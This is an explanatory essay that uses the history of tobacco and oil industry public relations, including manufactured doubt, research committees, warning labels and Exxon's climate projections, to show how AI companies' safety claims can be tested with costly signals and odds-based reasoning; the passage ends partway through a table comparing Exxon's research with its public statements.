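# Lessons from industry public relations history for reading AI company safety claims

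## What a company safety claim is and how history can test it

A company safety claim is a company's public statement about how dangerous its product is, or about what the company does or will do to reduce the danger. Cigarette makers, oil companies, chemical firms, nuclear plant operators and AI companies have all made such claims. Customers, voters and legislators usually cannot check them because the company ran the tests and holds the results. The company also stands to lose money if the public becomes alarmed.

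Older industries are useful here because, decades later, the public can look up what their products did to people. In some cases, people can also read what a company's staff wrote to one another while its spokesmen were reassuring the public. Readers can learn from these cases how companies behaved when they meant what they said and when they did not, and apply this to claims whose outcome nobody knows yet.

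### Four kinds of claim

A company may claim that its product is safe, that the danger is unproven, that it is taking safety measures, or that it will take them later. Testing each kind of claim requires different evidence.

Harm from ordinary use refutes the claim that a product is safe. An honest company can still make that claim by mistake, because careful testing may miss an illness that takes twenty years to appear. To prove deceit rather than error, a critic must also show that people inside the company knew of the harm when it made the claim.

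The claim "the danger is unproven" is harder to test because it can be literally true when a company makes it, and early in the study of a hazard it often is. Later proof of harm does not mean the claim was false when it was made. Its accuracy depends on the evidence at the time, and above all on what the company's own scientists had concluded. A company misreports what it knows if it keeps calling the question open after its own laboratory has confirmed the danger.

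The claim "We are taking measures" fails if the measures do not exist or if they do not work. *INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026), a paper on a search tool for corporate archives, describes a case of the second kind involving the weedkiller paraquat. Its British maker, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), knew that people died after swallowing it, and in 1968 considered adding a drug that causes vomiting. A company chemist concluded that no such drug would work fast enough to stop the body absorbing a lethal dose. In 1971 another company scientist judged one candidate "not suitable" for the same reason. ICI chose that compound in 1976 and marketed it as a safety feature. Checking only whether the product contained the additive would have made the safety claim appear true.

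A company's promise to act later fails only when the due date passes and the company has not done what it promised, so a promise with no date and no specific action may never fail. The commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023 include the line "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores this line with a yes-or-no question: does the company empower a trust and safety team that it explicitly mentions? That question can be checked, but it is much narrower than what most people would understand by the promise.

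### Doubt, front groups and voluntary codes

Manufactured doubt is the deliberate misrepresentation of evidence to make a known or likely harm seem unsettled. *The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) includes the sugar industry as an example, because it blamed dietary fat to draw attention away from sugar's part in heart and metabolic disease. Intent distinguishes manufactured doubt from ordinary scientific criticism. Scientists criticise one another's study designs every day, and an industry scientist who does so may be right. Goldberg and Vandenberg concede that they could not always determine intent and had to infer it from the accounts they read.

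A front group is an organisation that appears independent while an industry funds or directs it and hides or plays down that role. A trade association that lobbies under its members' names is not a front group. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts how cigarette makers supported research organisations that would call for more studies, which gave the public an impression of scientific controversy. This is a near example, since such an organisation becomes a front group when people think it is independent and its funders are content to let them.

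A voluntary code, such as the White House commitments, is a set of safety rules that companies adopt without being legally required to. Some codes constrain their members tightly and others hardly at all, depending on who checks compliance and what happens to a member that breaks the rules.

The newest claims come from frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, able to write, program and analyse across many subjects. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Bommasani and colleagues also counted models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent among the frontier in March 2025. The dangers range from criminals using a model for fraud or cyberattacks to models acting harmfully outside human control. Many of these companies have published a safety framework, a document stating which dangerous abilities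 the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Bommasani and colleagues observe that the companies hold the fullest information about their own models' abilities and risks, which puts outsiders in roughly the position of smokers in the 1950s. They also caution that their comparisons with tobacco and oil do not imply that AI companies share those industries' motives. That seems the right starting point for examining, claim by claim, whether a given company's conduct resembles the older cases.

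### Costly signals

Economists have studied a closely related problem since 1973, when Michael Spence asked how an employer can tell able job applicants from the rest. He answered that a qualification helps the employer do this only if less able people find it harder to get. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on environmental ratings of companies, applies the same condition to business: a signal is informative when it is too expensive for poor performers to imitate. Shutting down a coal boiler can meet that test. Publishing a net-zero emissions pledge costs almost nothing, whatever the company then does, and economists call such communication "cheap talk".

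A costly signal is an act that burdens an insincere company much more than a sincere one. A television campaign about responsibility may cost millions, but it isn't a costly signal in this sense, because an honest company and a dishonest one would pay the same. A company does send a costly signal when it invites an external evaluator (an organisation outside the company that tests its models or inspects its safety practices) and lets it publish whatever it finds. A company with little to hide gives up some time and privacy, while one whose public statements contradict its test results risks exposure.

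In a 2023 brief on AI, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defined a costly signal slightly differently, as one whose sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm for backing down. The brief distinguishes four ways a sender can incur such harm.

- *Tying hands* means making a commitment before an audience that may punish a retreat, such as a public promise to test models.
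- *Sunk costs* fall at the start, as with large investments in testing facilities.
- *Installment costs* fall later and keep falling, as with continuing verification of AI systems or accounting for the use of AI chips.
- *Reducible costs* also fall at the start, but the sender can recover them over time depending on what it does, as with investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

Some of these mechanisms separate sincere companies from insincere ones better than others. Tying hands works only if someone notices when a company backs out of its commitment and penalizes it. A testing facility costs the same whoever builds it, so building one is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that the facility would be wasted on a company that didn't intend to act on the tests. If the facility also brings good publicity, an insincere company may think it worth the money.

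### A rule for updating on evidence

How far should a given act move an observer's opinion? Bayes' theorem, the standard rule of probability for learning from evidence, gives an answer that needs only multiplication. Call a company sincere if it believes its safety claims and intends to keep its promises. Then:

*posterior odds of sincerity = prior odds × (chance that a sincere company does this ÷ chance that an insincere one does)*

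The prior odds describe the observer's belief before the act, and the posterior odds describe what that belief should be afterward. The fraction in brackets determines how much the odds change. If sincere and insincere companies perform an act equally often, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, even if the act sounds admirable.

Suppose an observer starts at even odds, 1 to 1, that a company is sincere. Suppose 90% of sincere companies and 80% of insincere ones would sign a pledge, while 60% of sincere companies and 15% of insincere ones would take a demanding step, such as giving an outside inspector the right to publish. These percentages are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

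| What the company does | Fraction | Odds of sincerity, from 1 to 1 | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the pledge | 0.90 ÷ 0.80 | 1.125 to 1 | 53% |
| Declines the pledge | 0.10 ÷ 0.20 | 0.5 to 1 | 33% |
| Takes the costly step | 0.60 ÷ 0.15 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Does not take it | 0.40 ÷ 0.85 | 0.47 to 1 | 32% |

Signing the pledge barely changes the odds that a company is sincere. Refusing changes them much more, because on these numbers insincere companies refuse twice as often as sincere ones. So a pledge that nearly every company signs may still be useful, mainly for what it reveals about those that refuse. The result also depends on the starting odds. A sceptic who starts with odds of 1 to 4 in favour of the company being sincere, and then sees it take the costly step, reaches only even odds.

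Multiplying the fractions for several acts is valid only if each act adds new information. Three pledges from a public relations office that would have issued all three or none count as roughly one. Evidence that a company is sincere also doesn't show that its product is safe, because the company may be mistaken.

Nobody has measured the real percentages. History can at least constrain the guess about insincere companies, because it shows which reassuring acts were easy for companies that were deceiving the public. Using history this way requires some way of knowing what those companies privately believed.

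### How historians learn what companies believed

The main evidence is internal memos, studies and letters that companies did not mean to publish. Millions of them are free to read online in the Industry Documents Library at the University of California, San Francisco. The library opened in 2002 to house papers that cigarette makers had to disclose in the lawsuits of the 1990s, beginning with Minnesota's, and it later added documents from other industries.

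Lawsuits are still the chief source of documents in the UCSF Industry Documents Library. Each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant papers from the other, a process called discovery, and some of those papers then become public. They reach the library by court order, from lawyers and expert witnesses, and from the courts' electronic records. The library's *Collection Development Policy* (2024) lists other sources: freedom-of-information requests, the files of academics and journalists, existing archives, and the websites of companies and front groups. In December 2023 the library held over 15 million documents on tobacco and over 3 million on opioids, but only about 13,000 from the chemical industry and 1,100 on fossil fuels. The total has since passed 26 million, according to Kate Tasker's *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review*. Additions that year included more than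 two million papers from the e-cigarette maker Juul, which a settlement with several states had made public.

Akselrad and Proctor, both at Stanford University, estimate that the library holds some 150 million pages, more than anyone can read. In 2026 they described INDRA, an AI tool that searches it together with several other archives. The user picks a set of documents, and a language model, Anthropic's Claude, answers questions from that set. It cites a document for each factual claim and labels whatever it infers or draws from its training. A separate script checks every quotation against the source text without using AI. In the developers' tests, INDRA invented none of 3,643 quotations and attributed about 0.5% of real ones to the wrong document, while an ordinary Claude model given the same papers misattributed between 5% and 9%. To trace the paraquat additive, Akselrad and Proctor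 used INDRA to search for every passage with "paraquat" within fifty words of "emetic", and found 222.

The tool has a weakness that human readers share. Akselrad and Proctor call it gullibility. After reading extracts from Exxon's employee magazines, INDRA gave a far kinder account of the company's attitude to climate science than decades of scholarship support. Some of the papers are traps in a stronger sense, because their writers expected a court to read them one day. Cigarette makers began to require guarded language in memos by the 1970s, after a change in court rules had widened discovery. The odds rule shows how to treat such material. Honest and dishonest companies alike produce reassuring memos, so a reassuring memo moves the odds little. An admission of harm deserves more weight, since a company has little reason to stage one. (Proctor, it should be said, testifies as an expert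 for people suing cigarette makers.)

### What the archives leave out

The larger difficulty is that only some companies' papers reach an archive. *Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research* (Wieland, Rutkow and colleagues, 2014) found 361 health studies that drew on internal company documents. Of these, 90% concerned tobacco and 97% relied on papers from litigation. Only nine studies obtained documents through the company's cooperation. *Unveiling chemical industry secrets*, a 2025 review, found a similar pattern in the chemical industry, where 15 of 18 articles based on internal industry papers used material from lawsuits.

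Fewer internal documents are available from companies that nobody sued. *“Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda” in China* examines how British American Tobacco tried to shape Chinese policy on second-hand smoke, but access to papers from the company's Chinese subsidiary was limited because the subsidiary was not a defendant in the lawsuits. The records of companies that were sued also have gaps. Many tobacco documents remain closed because the companies call them privileged legal communications, a label they often use to avoid disclosure, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*. Tobacco companies also have a history of destroying documents, so *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* treats its own findings as a conservative account.

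The archives therefore underrepresent both honest companies and deceitful ones that were never caught. Honest companies gave people little reason to sue, so their candid memos stayed private, as did the papers of the undetected liars. Missing the honest companies makes business look worse than it was, while missing the undetected liars makes it look better. No one knows which gap is larger, so we can't reliably estimate how common deceit is by counting deceitful companies in the archives.

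The odds rule has a more specific problem. It requires knowing how often both exposed and honest companies did something, such as fund university research or sign a code, and archives can show this only for the exposed companies. If nine in ten exposed companies had funded research, but nine in ten honest ones had too, then funding research today would not count against a company. Studies that begin from known offenders have the same problem. Goldberg and Vandenberg, for example, chose their five cases partly because each was already well documented.

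Other kinds of evidence depend less on court cases. Operating data from every plant in an industry cover the good performers as well as the bad. Public records often show what a company did after a rule tightened or a rival product appeared, whether or not anyone took the company to court.

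## Tobacco: how an industry manufactured doubt

Archives hold far more documents from cigarette makers than from any other industry, so tobacco is the case where readers can most closely compare what companies told the public with what they knew. The industry's campaign began in response to medical research published between 1950 and 1953.

### The evidence by the end of 1953

By the 1930s surgeons had noticed that most of their lung cancer patients smoked, but this proved little because most men smoked. In 1950 two teams compared hospital patients who had lung cancer with similar patients who didn't, asking both groups how much they had smoked. Ernst Wynder, then a medical student, and Evarts Graham, a well-known surgeon and heavy smoker who doubted the link, studied 684 patients in the United States. In London, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found few non-smokers in either group,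 2 among 649 men with lung cancer and 27 among 649 without it, but the cancer patients had smoked more heavily. Doll and Hill gave reasons for rejecting the possibilities that the cancer patients had exaggerated their smoking or that the interviewers had biased the answers. In 1952 they reported the same result from nearly 1,500 cases.

Researchers had published at least five such studies by late 1953, according to *United States' Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D.*, testimony that Brandt, a Harvard historian of medicine, gave in 2004 as an expert for the US government in its lawsuit against the cigarette makers. In September 1953 Joseph Garland, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, wrote that the association was strong enough to be "proof within the everyday meaning of the word". That December Wynder and Graham added an animal experiment. They painted tar from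 cigarette smoke on the backs of mice, and more than half of the mice developed tumours.

At least one company had reviewed the same evidence. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a research scientist at R. J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel, surveyed the published work and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. The company did not publish his survey.

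### The meeting at the Plaza Hotel

Magazines reported the findings to the public, most famously *Reader's Digest* in December 1952 under the title "Cancer by the Carton". Cigarette sales and tobacco shares fell. Paul Hahn, president of American Tobacco, then invited the heads of the other large companies to the Plaza Hotel in New York on 14 December 1953, and only Liggett declined. The companies' heads had not met as a group since 1939 because they feared that working together would look like an antitrust violation.

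The outside guests were public relations men from Hill and Knowlton. The tobacco executives had in mind a "Tobacco Industry Committee for Public Information". John Hill, the firm's head, doubted this would work, because companies that merely called the danger unproven would look self-interested. He advised them to sponsor research and to put the word "research" in the committee's name. His firm's papers, which Brandt read in a Wisconsin archive, include an early assessment of the task: "There is only one problem – confidence, and how to establish it". In the same document, the firm told each client not to hint that its own brand was less risky than the others.

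Timothy Hartnett, president of Brown & Williamson and the committee's future chairman, was treating a finding of harm as a problem of presentation before the committee existed. On 15 December he wrote that cancer research could be only half an answer and that the other half was public relations, which he described as a selling tool. He expected one of the roughest hurdles to be "how to handle significantly negative research results, if, as, and when they develop".

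### The Frank Statement and its promises

"A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" appeared as an advertisement in 448 newspapers across 258 cities on 4 January 1954 and reached an estimated 43 million people. Hill and Knowlton executives wrote it, and the tobacco companies signed it. The companies told readers that research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer, that authorities disagreed about which was to blame, and that there was no proof that cigarettes were a cause. They added that the statistics linking smoking to the disease could apply equally to many other aspects of modern life. They then declared, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health," and made a set of promises.

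| What the companies promised | What they did |
|---|---|
| To treat people's health as a responsibility above every other business consideration | Kept selling and promoting cigarettes, and kept denying proof of harm, after a Reynolds chemist isolated cancer-causing compounds in Camel smoke in 1956 and wrote that the company needed a way to remove them |
| To assist research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" | Paid for a great deal of research, but in the first decade little of it concerned cigarette smoke or the health of smokers |
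| To put a scientist of unimpeachable integrity and national repute in charge | Appointed Clarence Cook Little, a biologist and former university president who had the repute and who resisted the idea that cigarettes cause cancer |
| To appoint an advisory board of scientists with no stake in the industry | Appointed a board of outside scientists, recruited sceptics to it, and sent public relations staff to its meetings until 1964 |
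| To cooperate closely with those who safeguard public health | Attacked the conclusions of the US Surgeon General in 1959 and of Britain's Royal College of Physicians in 1962 |

The companies kept the promises that an outsider could verify, such as appointing a director and a board, but broke the ones that would have reduced their sales.

### How the research committee worked

The Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC), which the tobacco companies funded, started work in January 1954. Hartnett, by then retired from Brown & Williamson, became its first chairman. Its executive director, W. T. Hoyt, came from Hill and Knowlton and had no scientific training. Hill and Knowlton executives and industry scientists picked Little as scientific director. A committee of industry lawyers oversaw TIRC's work with possible lawsuits in mind.

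Scientists at universities and hospitals applied for grants, and the advisory board chose among the applications. The companies emphasised this in their *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), written for the same lawsuit, and Brandt conceded under cross-examination that the board always decided what to fund. But the industry had already influenced those decisions by selecting the director and recruiting the board. Little called himself "an ultraconservative about cause and effect relationships". He argued that studies of cigarettes could delay research into the basic origins of cancer, and he steered the programme toward those origins. A board that shared this outlook could choose freely on scientific merit and still neglect the main question of whether smoking caused cancer.

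So the committee funded work on genetics, cell biology, the mechanisms of cancer and its environmental causes other than tobacco. It mostly avoided research on what cigarette smoke contained and how it affected smokers' bodies. In 1958 three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured the United States and met company research directors, the advisory board and outside experts. All but one of the people they met believed that smoking causes lung cancer. The visitors reported that the board was supporting, "almost without exception", projects not directly related to smoking and lung cancer.

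Funding good research gave the companies time in several ways. Hardly any grants addressed whether smoking caused cancer, so they were unlikely to settle the question, and the companies could truthfully keep saying that more research was needed. Results that implicated a virus, a gene or polluted air gave them another reason to call cancer complicated. Grants also connected the industry with respected universities and, above all, gave the TIRC a reason to comment on other people's findings. Hoyt wrote in 1955 that the aim was for the public to look to the TIRC for answers "rather than to others".

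The industry followed this routine in November 1959, when US Surgeon General Leroy Burney wrote in an article that the weight of evidence implicated smoking as the principal cause of the rise in lung cancer. Hill and Knowlton learned of the article's contents before it appeared and had rebuttals from Little and others ready for the press. Newspapers ran them beside the story. The committee also sent doctors and dentists a free periodical, *Tobacco and Health*, whose circulation eventually passed 500,000.

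By then the industry had also set up the Tobacco Institute, founded in 1958 to lobby and to argue more aggressively. A lawyer for the institute explained that this kept Little "inviolate and untainted in his ivory tower". The lawyers wanted him as a credible witness. Neither body hid who paid for it, since both had "tobacco" in their names, so the TIRC was not a front group in the full sense. But the industry played down how far publicists and lawyers ran a committee that it presented as scientific.

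Americans bought 369 billion cigarettes in 1954 and 488 billion in 1961. Nobody knows how much of that growth the campaign caused, but sales did recover from the scare.

The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, lasted until the end of the century. The companies said it awarded over $300 million in grants to nearly 1,200 scientists, who produced at least 6,400 publications, some of which reported links between smoking and disease. From 1966 to 1990 it also administered "special projects", which the companies funded for use in lawsuits and regulatory disputes. In 1978 Sheldon Sommers, a member of the advisory board, protested when the council's lawyers advised against funding a study of nicotine and the nervous system. He suggested renaming the council the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research". The council approved the study two months later, which the companies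 cited as proof of the board's independence, though the episode also shows that lawyers were vetting research.

### What tobacco may have learned from sugar

Before the TIRC, American sugar companies had formed a similar body, the Sugar Research Foundation, in 1943 to fund research that supported their position. In 1954 the TIRC hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, as its associate scientific director.

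Historians disagree about how much this move explains. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, a study of sugar industry papers, Hockett was "positioned" to help tobacco companies learn from sugar's methods. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* goes further, claiming that the sugar industry invented many of the methods and that they then passed directly to tobacco. The dates favour the more cautious claim, because Hill had proposed the research committee, and the company heads had approved it, in December 1953, before Hockett took up his post. He may well have shaped how the committee handled grants. His hiring is still evidence that the cigarette makers could recruit someone with a decade of experience running industry-funded science.

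### Doubt, filters and tar figures

"Smoking and Health Proposal", an internal Brown & Williamson paper from 1969, described the strategy. "Doubt is our product", it said, because doubt was the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The paper also conceded that the company had no information to support a claim that cigarettes were good for anyone's health, so its message could go no further than doubt.

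The companies answered in their *Corrected Post-Trial Brief* that critics had taken the phrase out of context. They pointed out that in the same paper the author had written "Truth is our message" and urged colleagues to stick to well-documented facts. This does not help them much, because the author valued truth there for its power to "sustain a controversy", and a company can do that with well-chosen true statements. For example, the industry constantly repeated that some non-smokers get lung cancer, which is true, although no serious researcher had claimed otherwise.

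One marketing proposal can't show what a whole industry intended, but people elsewhere in the industry described the same plan. In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice-president of the Tobacco Institute, summed up the strategy to a colleague as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

For smokers who still worried, the companies offered filter cigarettes. These grew from a tiny part of the American market in 1950 to about half of it by 1960, helped by advertising that emphasized mildness and purity. In 1959 Burney wrote that no filter or treatment of tobacco had been shown to materially reduce the hazard of lung cancer.

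From 1967 the US government published the amount of tar that each cigarette brand delivered to a smoking machine, and the companies used low figures to sell "light" cigarettes. The machine takes the same puff every time, but people who switch to weaker cigarettes tend to puff harder, smoke more of them, or cover the tiny ventilation holes in the filter with their fingers, so they take in much more tar than the machine does. The figures accurately measured what the machine took in but misled smokers about what they would inhale. In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence that decades of changes to cigarette design had reduced the harm to public health.

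The companies later argued that the government was contradicting itself by accusing them both of denying that cigarettes were dangerous and of pretending that some were safer. But the two messages worked well together as marketing. The companies told smokers there was no proven reason to quit, and offered those who still worried a supposedly safer cigarette as an alternative to quitting.

### A warning label that protected the companies

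In January 1964 an expert committee under a new Surgeon General, Luther Terry, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men and that average smokers ran nine to ten times the risk of non-smokers. Terry had anticipated the industry's objections. He gave a list of about 150 candidates for the committee to several medical bodies and to the Tobacco Institute, let each strike out any name without explanation, and excluded anyone who had already taken a public position.

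The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, responded with a rule requiring packets and advertisements to warn that smoking could cause death from cancer and other diseases. Congress overrode it with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965, which required only the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" on packets and nothing in advertisements. The Act also barred federal agencies, states and cities from requiring any other health statement on the packet. When a national law stops states from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject, it is said to pre-empt them, and pre-emption has returned as an issue in the politics of AI. The Act protected cigarette makers from having to print stronger warnings required by states, and the label let them tell juries that a smoker who fell ill had been warned.

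In Britain, tobacco companies preferred voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing to legislation. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* reports that a 1989 strategic plan written for a major UK-based company shows the industry knew these agreements were ineffective. Ineffective agreements suited the companies, which promoted them to keep binding rules away and to gain credibility with ministers.

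### The settlement and the ruling

Lawsuits by American states in the 1990s forced the companies to hand over their files. In 1997 Liggett, which had stayed away from the Plaza Hotel meeting, broke with the other companies, admitted that smoking causes cancer and agreed to give the states documents. In November 1998 the four largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, on top of roughly $40 billion promised to the four states that had settled earlier. They recovered much of the cost by raising prices. They also accepted limits on marketing, but admitted no wrongdoing. The agreement dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and a third body that worked on indoor air, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts.

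A court judged the industry's conduct in the federal government's civil racketeering suit. Even before the trial, the case produced evidence about candour. In 2004 the court fined Philip Morris $2.75 million because eleven of its executives and officers had violated an order to preserve documents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

Judge Gladys Kessler ruled on 17 August 2006, in an opinion with more than 4,000 findings of fact. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, held that the companies had devised a scheme to defraud consumers in most, though not all, of the areas the government alleged. They had falsely denied the harm of smoking for decades, and had begun doing so jointly in the 1950s while their own documents recognised the link. She also found that they had:

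- denied that nicotine was addictive while designing cigarettes to deliver enough of it to keep people smoking;
- misled smokers about light and low-tar brands;
- marketed to young people while denying it;
- disputed the danger of second-hand smoke in public against what they knew.

She found Liggett not liable, as the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported.

The penalties were light compared with the findings. An appeals court had already barred the government from seeking $280 billion in past profits, so Kessler could order only measures to prevent future fraud. She banned words such as "light" and "mild" and told the companies to publish corrective statements. Their appeals almost entirely failed, according to Public Citizen's *Read a federal judge's opinion in the government's RICO litigation*, but they delayed the statements, which reached newspapers and television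 only in 2017 and 2018. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Racketeering Verdict* reports that the statements reached some 200,000 shops in 2023, almost seventy years after the Frank Statement.

### The companies' defence

The companies had a more serious defence than they are usually credited with. They said that scientists really had disagreed before 1964 about whether smoking caused cancer, and they could name doubters who took no tobacco money. Lewis Robbins, chief of cancer control at the Public Health Service, said in 1961 that causation was unproven because there was no experimental evidence. Brandt admitted on the stand that there had been a controversy. Kessler herself dated the scientific consensus to 1964, later than Brandt did.

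The best-known critic was R. A. Fisher, the leading statistician of the age, who suggested that some inherited trait might make people both inclined to smoke and prone to lung cancer. This was a fair question, and the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues answered it in 1959. They reasoned that if smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, and smoking itself has no effect, then a hidden trait that produced the gap would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody had found or even proposed such a trait. Fisher and his fellow sceptic Joseph Berkson later became paid consultants to the industry, Brandt testified, and the industry kept broadcasting their objections after researchers had answered them.

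The companies then argued that a mistaken opinion is not fraud. They said the government had to show that the particular people who said "not proven" did not believe what they were saying, and that the views of a few dissenting chemists did not show this. They added that the public had never believed them anyway, which affects how much damage the statements did but not whether they were honest.

Internal documents defeat the argument about opinion because they show what the companies knew and withheld. Alan Rodgman, the Reynolds chemist who had found carcinogens in Camel smoke, wrote in 1962 that the evidence against cigarettes was "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant". He asked how a company that pleaded "not proven" could justify withholding its own data on smoke. Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson, wrote in 1963 that nicotine is addictive and that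 the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. A spokesman who has not been shown the laboratory reports may sincerely believe a reassuring statement, but the company that employs both him and the chemist is still misreporting what it knows.

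The documents do not prove that every man who signed the Frank Statement in January 1954 thought cigarettes caused cancer. Teague had found only that the data tended to support that conclusion, and "no proof" was then a defensible, if generous, reading. The case for deceit grows stronger with each later year, because the industry kept repeating the same message as the evidence accumulated.

### What a reader could have noticed in 1954

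A newspaper reader on 4 January 1954 did not know about Teague's survey or Hartnett's memo. An honest industry that believed it was falsely accused would probably also have hired a distinguished scientist and paid for research, so by the odds rule those acts should hardly have changed the reader's opinion.

Other features were visible to the public. In the same advertisement, the companies said they believed their products were harmless and promised to find out whether they were. They gave no date for an answer, did not say what result would count as proof, and did not commit to any action if the products turned out to be harmful. Two months later George Weissman, a vice-president of Philip Morris, told tobacco distributors that the company would stop business the next day if it knew its product was harmful, but he did not say what evidence would be enough for it to know.

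Readers could check one of the advertisement's claims in a medical library. The companies said the statistics could equally be used to blame many other aspects of modern life. Doll and Hill had compared patients of similar age and background to deal with that kind of objection, and had published their reasons for ruling out the alternative explanations they could think of.

The most informative sign was who controlled the money. Many researchers had urged the industry to give its funds to the National Research Council, the American Cancer Society or the National Cancer Institute, arguing that people would believe only an independent verdict. Doing so would have been a credible sign of sincerity, because the industry would have given up control of the research. Instead it kept that control, and within months it had appointed a retired cigarette executive to chair its research committee and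 announced this in a press release. After a few years, readers could also go through the committee's annual reports and count how many grants had anything to do with cigarettes, without waiting for a leak or lawsuit.

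## Oil companies and climate change: what they knew and what they said

Exxon's scientists reported their climate findings to management and also published many of them, whereas cigarette makers kept their most damaging research to themselves. Readers can therefore compare what Exxon's experts told their managers and other scientists with what the public read in newspapers. Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until they merged as ExxonMobil in 1999, and their earlier separation became central to the company's defence.

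### What Exxon's scientists projected

In July 1977 James Black, an Exxon scientist, briefed the company's management committee on the greenhouse effect. He showed a graph from a climatologist's recent work projecting that carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. Exxon then built its own research programme. In 1982 an internal briefing that circulated widely among managers estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air could raise the average temperature by 1.3 to 3.1°C.

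In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked how the company's forecasts had turned out. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications and found 12 with projections they could test: seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003. These contained 16 temperature projections. Company scientists had produced 12 of the projections with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic partners, and had taken the other four from outside work.

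The team compared each projection with observed temperatures from its publication to 2019, or to its final year if that came sooner. They first compared degrees of warming per decade. But a good climate model can fail that test merely because its user guessed wrongly how much coal and oil people would burn. So they also compared warming with forcing, the extra heating from greenhouse gases in watts per square metre:

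*implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)*

Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts per square metre of forcing, so the result is roughly the warming that a projection implies for a doubling. Where a document gave only carbon dioxide levels, the team estimated the forcing as 5.35 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later level to the starting level.

The team called a projection consistent with reality if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. On warming per decade, 10 of the 16 projections were consistent (63%). Of the other six, four forecast too little warming and two too much. After adjustment for forcing, 12 of the 16 were consistent (75%). Some graphs showed high, low and central versions of one forecast. When the team counted each graph or table once, 10 of 12 were consistent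 on warming per decade (83%) and 9 of 12 on the adjusted measure (75%). The headline range of 63 to 83% comes from these different ways of counting.

Passing this test is easier for a vague forecast, because wide error bars are more likely to include the truth. A skill score measures something else, namely how much better a forecast did than a naive rival. Here the rival was a forecast of no temperature change at all:

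*skill score = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of forecasting no change)*

Suppose a scientist forecast warming of 0.26°C per decade and the world warmed by 0.20°C per decade. The scientist's forecast was off by 0.06°C, and a forecast of no warming would have been off by 0.20°C, so the skill score is 70%. A perfect forecast scores 100%, one no better than the forecast of no warming scores zero, and a worse one scores below zero.

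Exxon's and ExxonMobil's own models scored an average of 72% on warming per decade, and all 16 projections averaged 67%. Eighteen academic and government models from 1970 to 2007 averaged 69%. Individual scores varied widely. The central forecast in a 1985 paper by Martin Hoffert, an academic, and Brian Flannery of Exxon scored 99%. The 1977 projection overestimated warming and, once the team adjusted for forcing, did worse than a forecast of no change.

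These scores show that the company had good scientists, but they can't by themselves prove deceit. Nobody in 1982 knew how warm 2019 would be, and an executive could honestly have doubted a model that later proved right. What the scientists told managers at the time is better evidence of what the company knew. Their average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, almost the same as the outside scientists' 0.19°C. They reported an uncertainty of about 21% either way, not much larger than the outsiders' 16%. According to Supran and colleagues, the company's scientists never suggested that human-caused warming would not occur.

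### What the company said in public

Public statements by Mobil, Exxon and ExxonMobil were often much less certain than their scientists' work. In 1999 Lee Raymond, the chief executive, said that projections of future climate rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". Supran and colleagues compared several such statements with the scientists' work.

| What company scientists had reported | What the company later said or left out |
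|---|---|
| A 1982 projection implied that 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would bring 1.3°C more warming than 450 | In 2015 chief executive Rex Tillerson said nobody really knew how the effects of those two levels would differ, because the models were not good enough |
| Eleven documents from 1979 to 1985 estimated when human-caused warming would become detectable, with a middle estimate of 2000, give or take five years | In 2004 ExxonMobil said uncertainties still limited any objective measure of the human role in recent climate change |
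| Black's 1977 briefing anticipated an unusually hot period, not an ice age | In 2001 a press release recalled that people had worried about global cooling in the 1970s |
| Five studies from 1982 to 2005 estimated how much more carbon people could emit while limiting warming to about 2°C | Supran and colleagues knew of no case in which the company alerted investors or the public to this limit |

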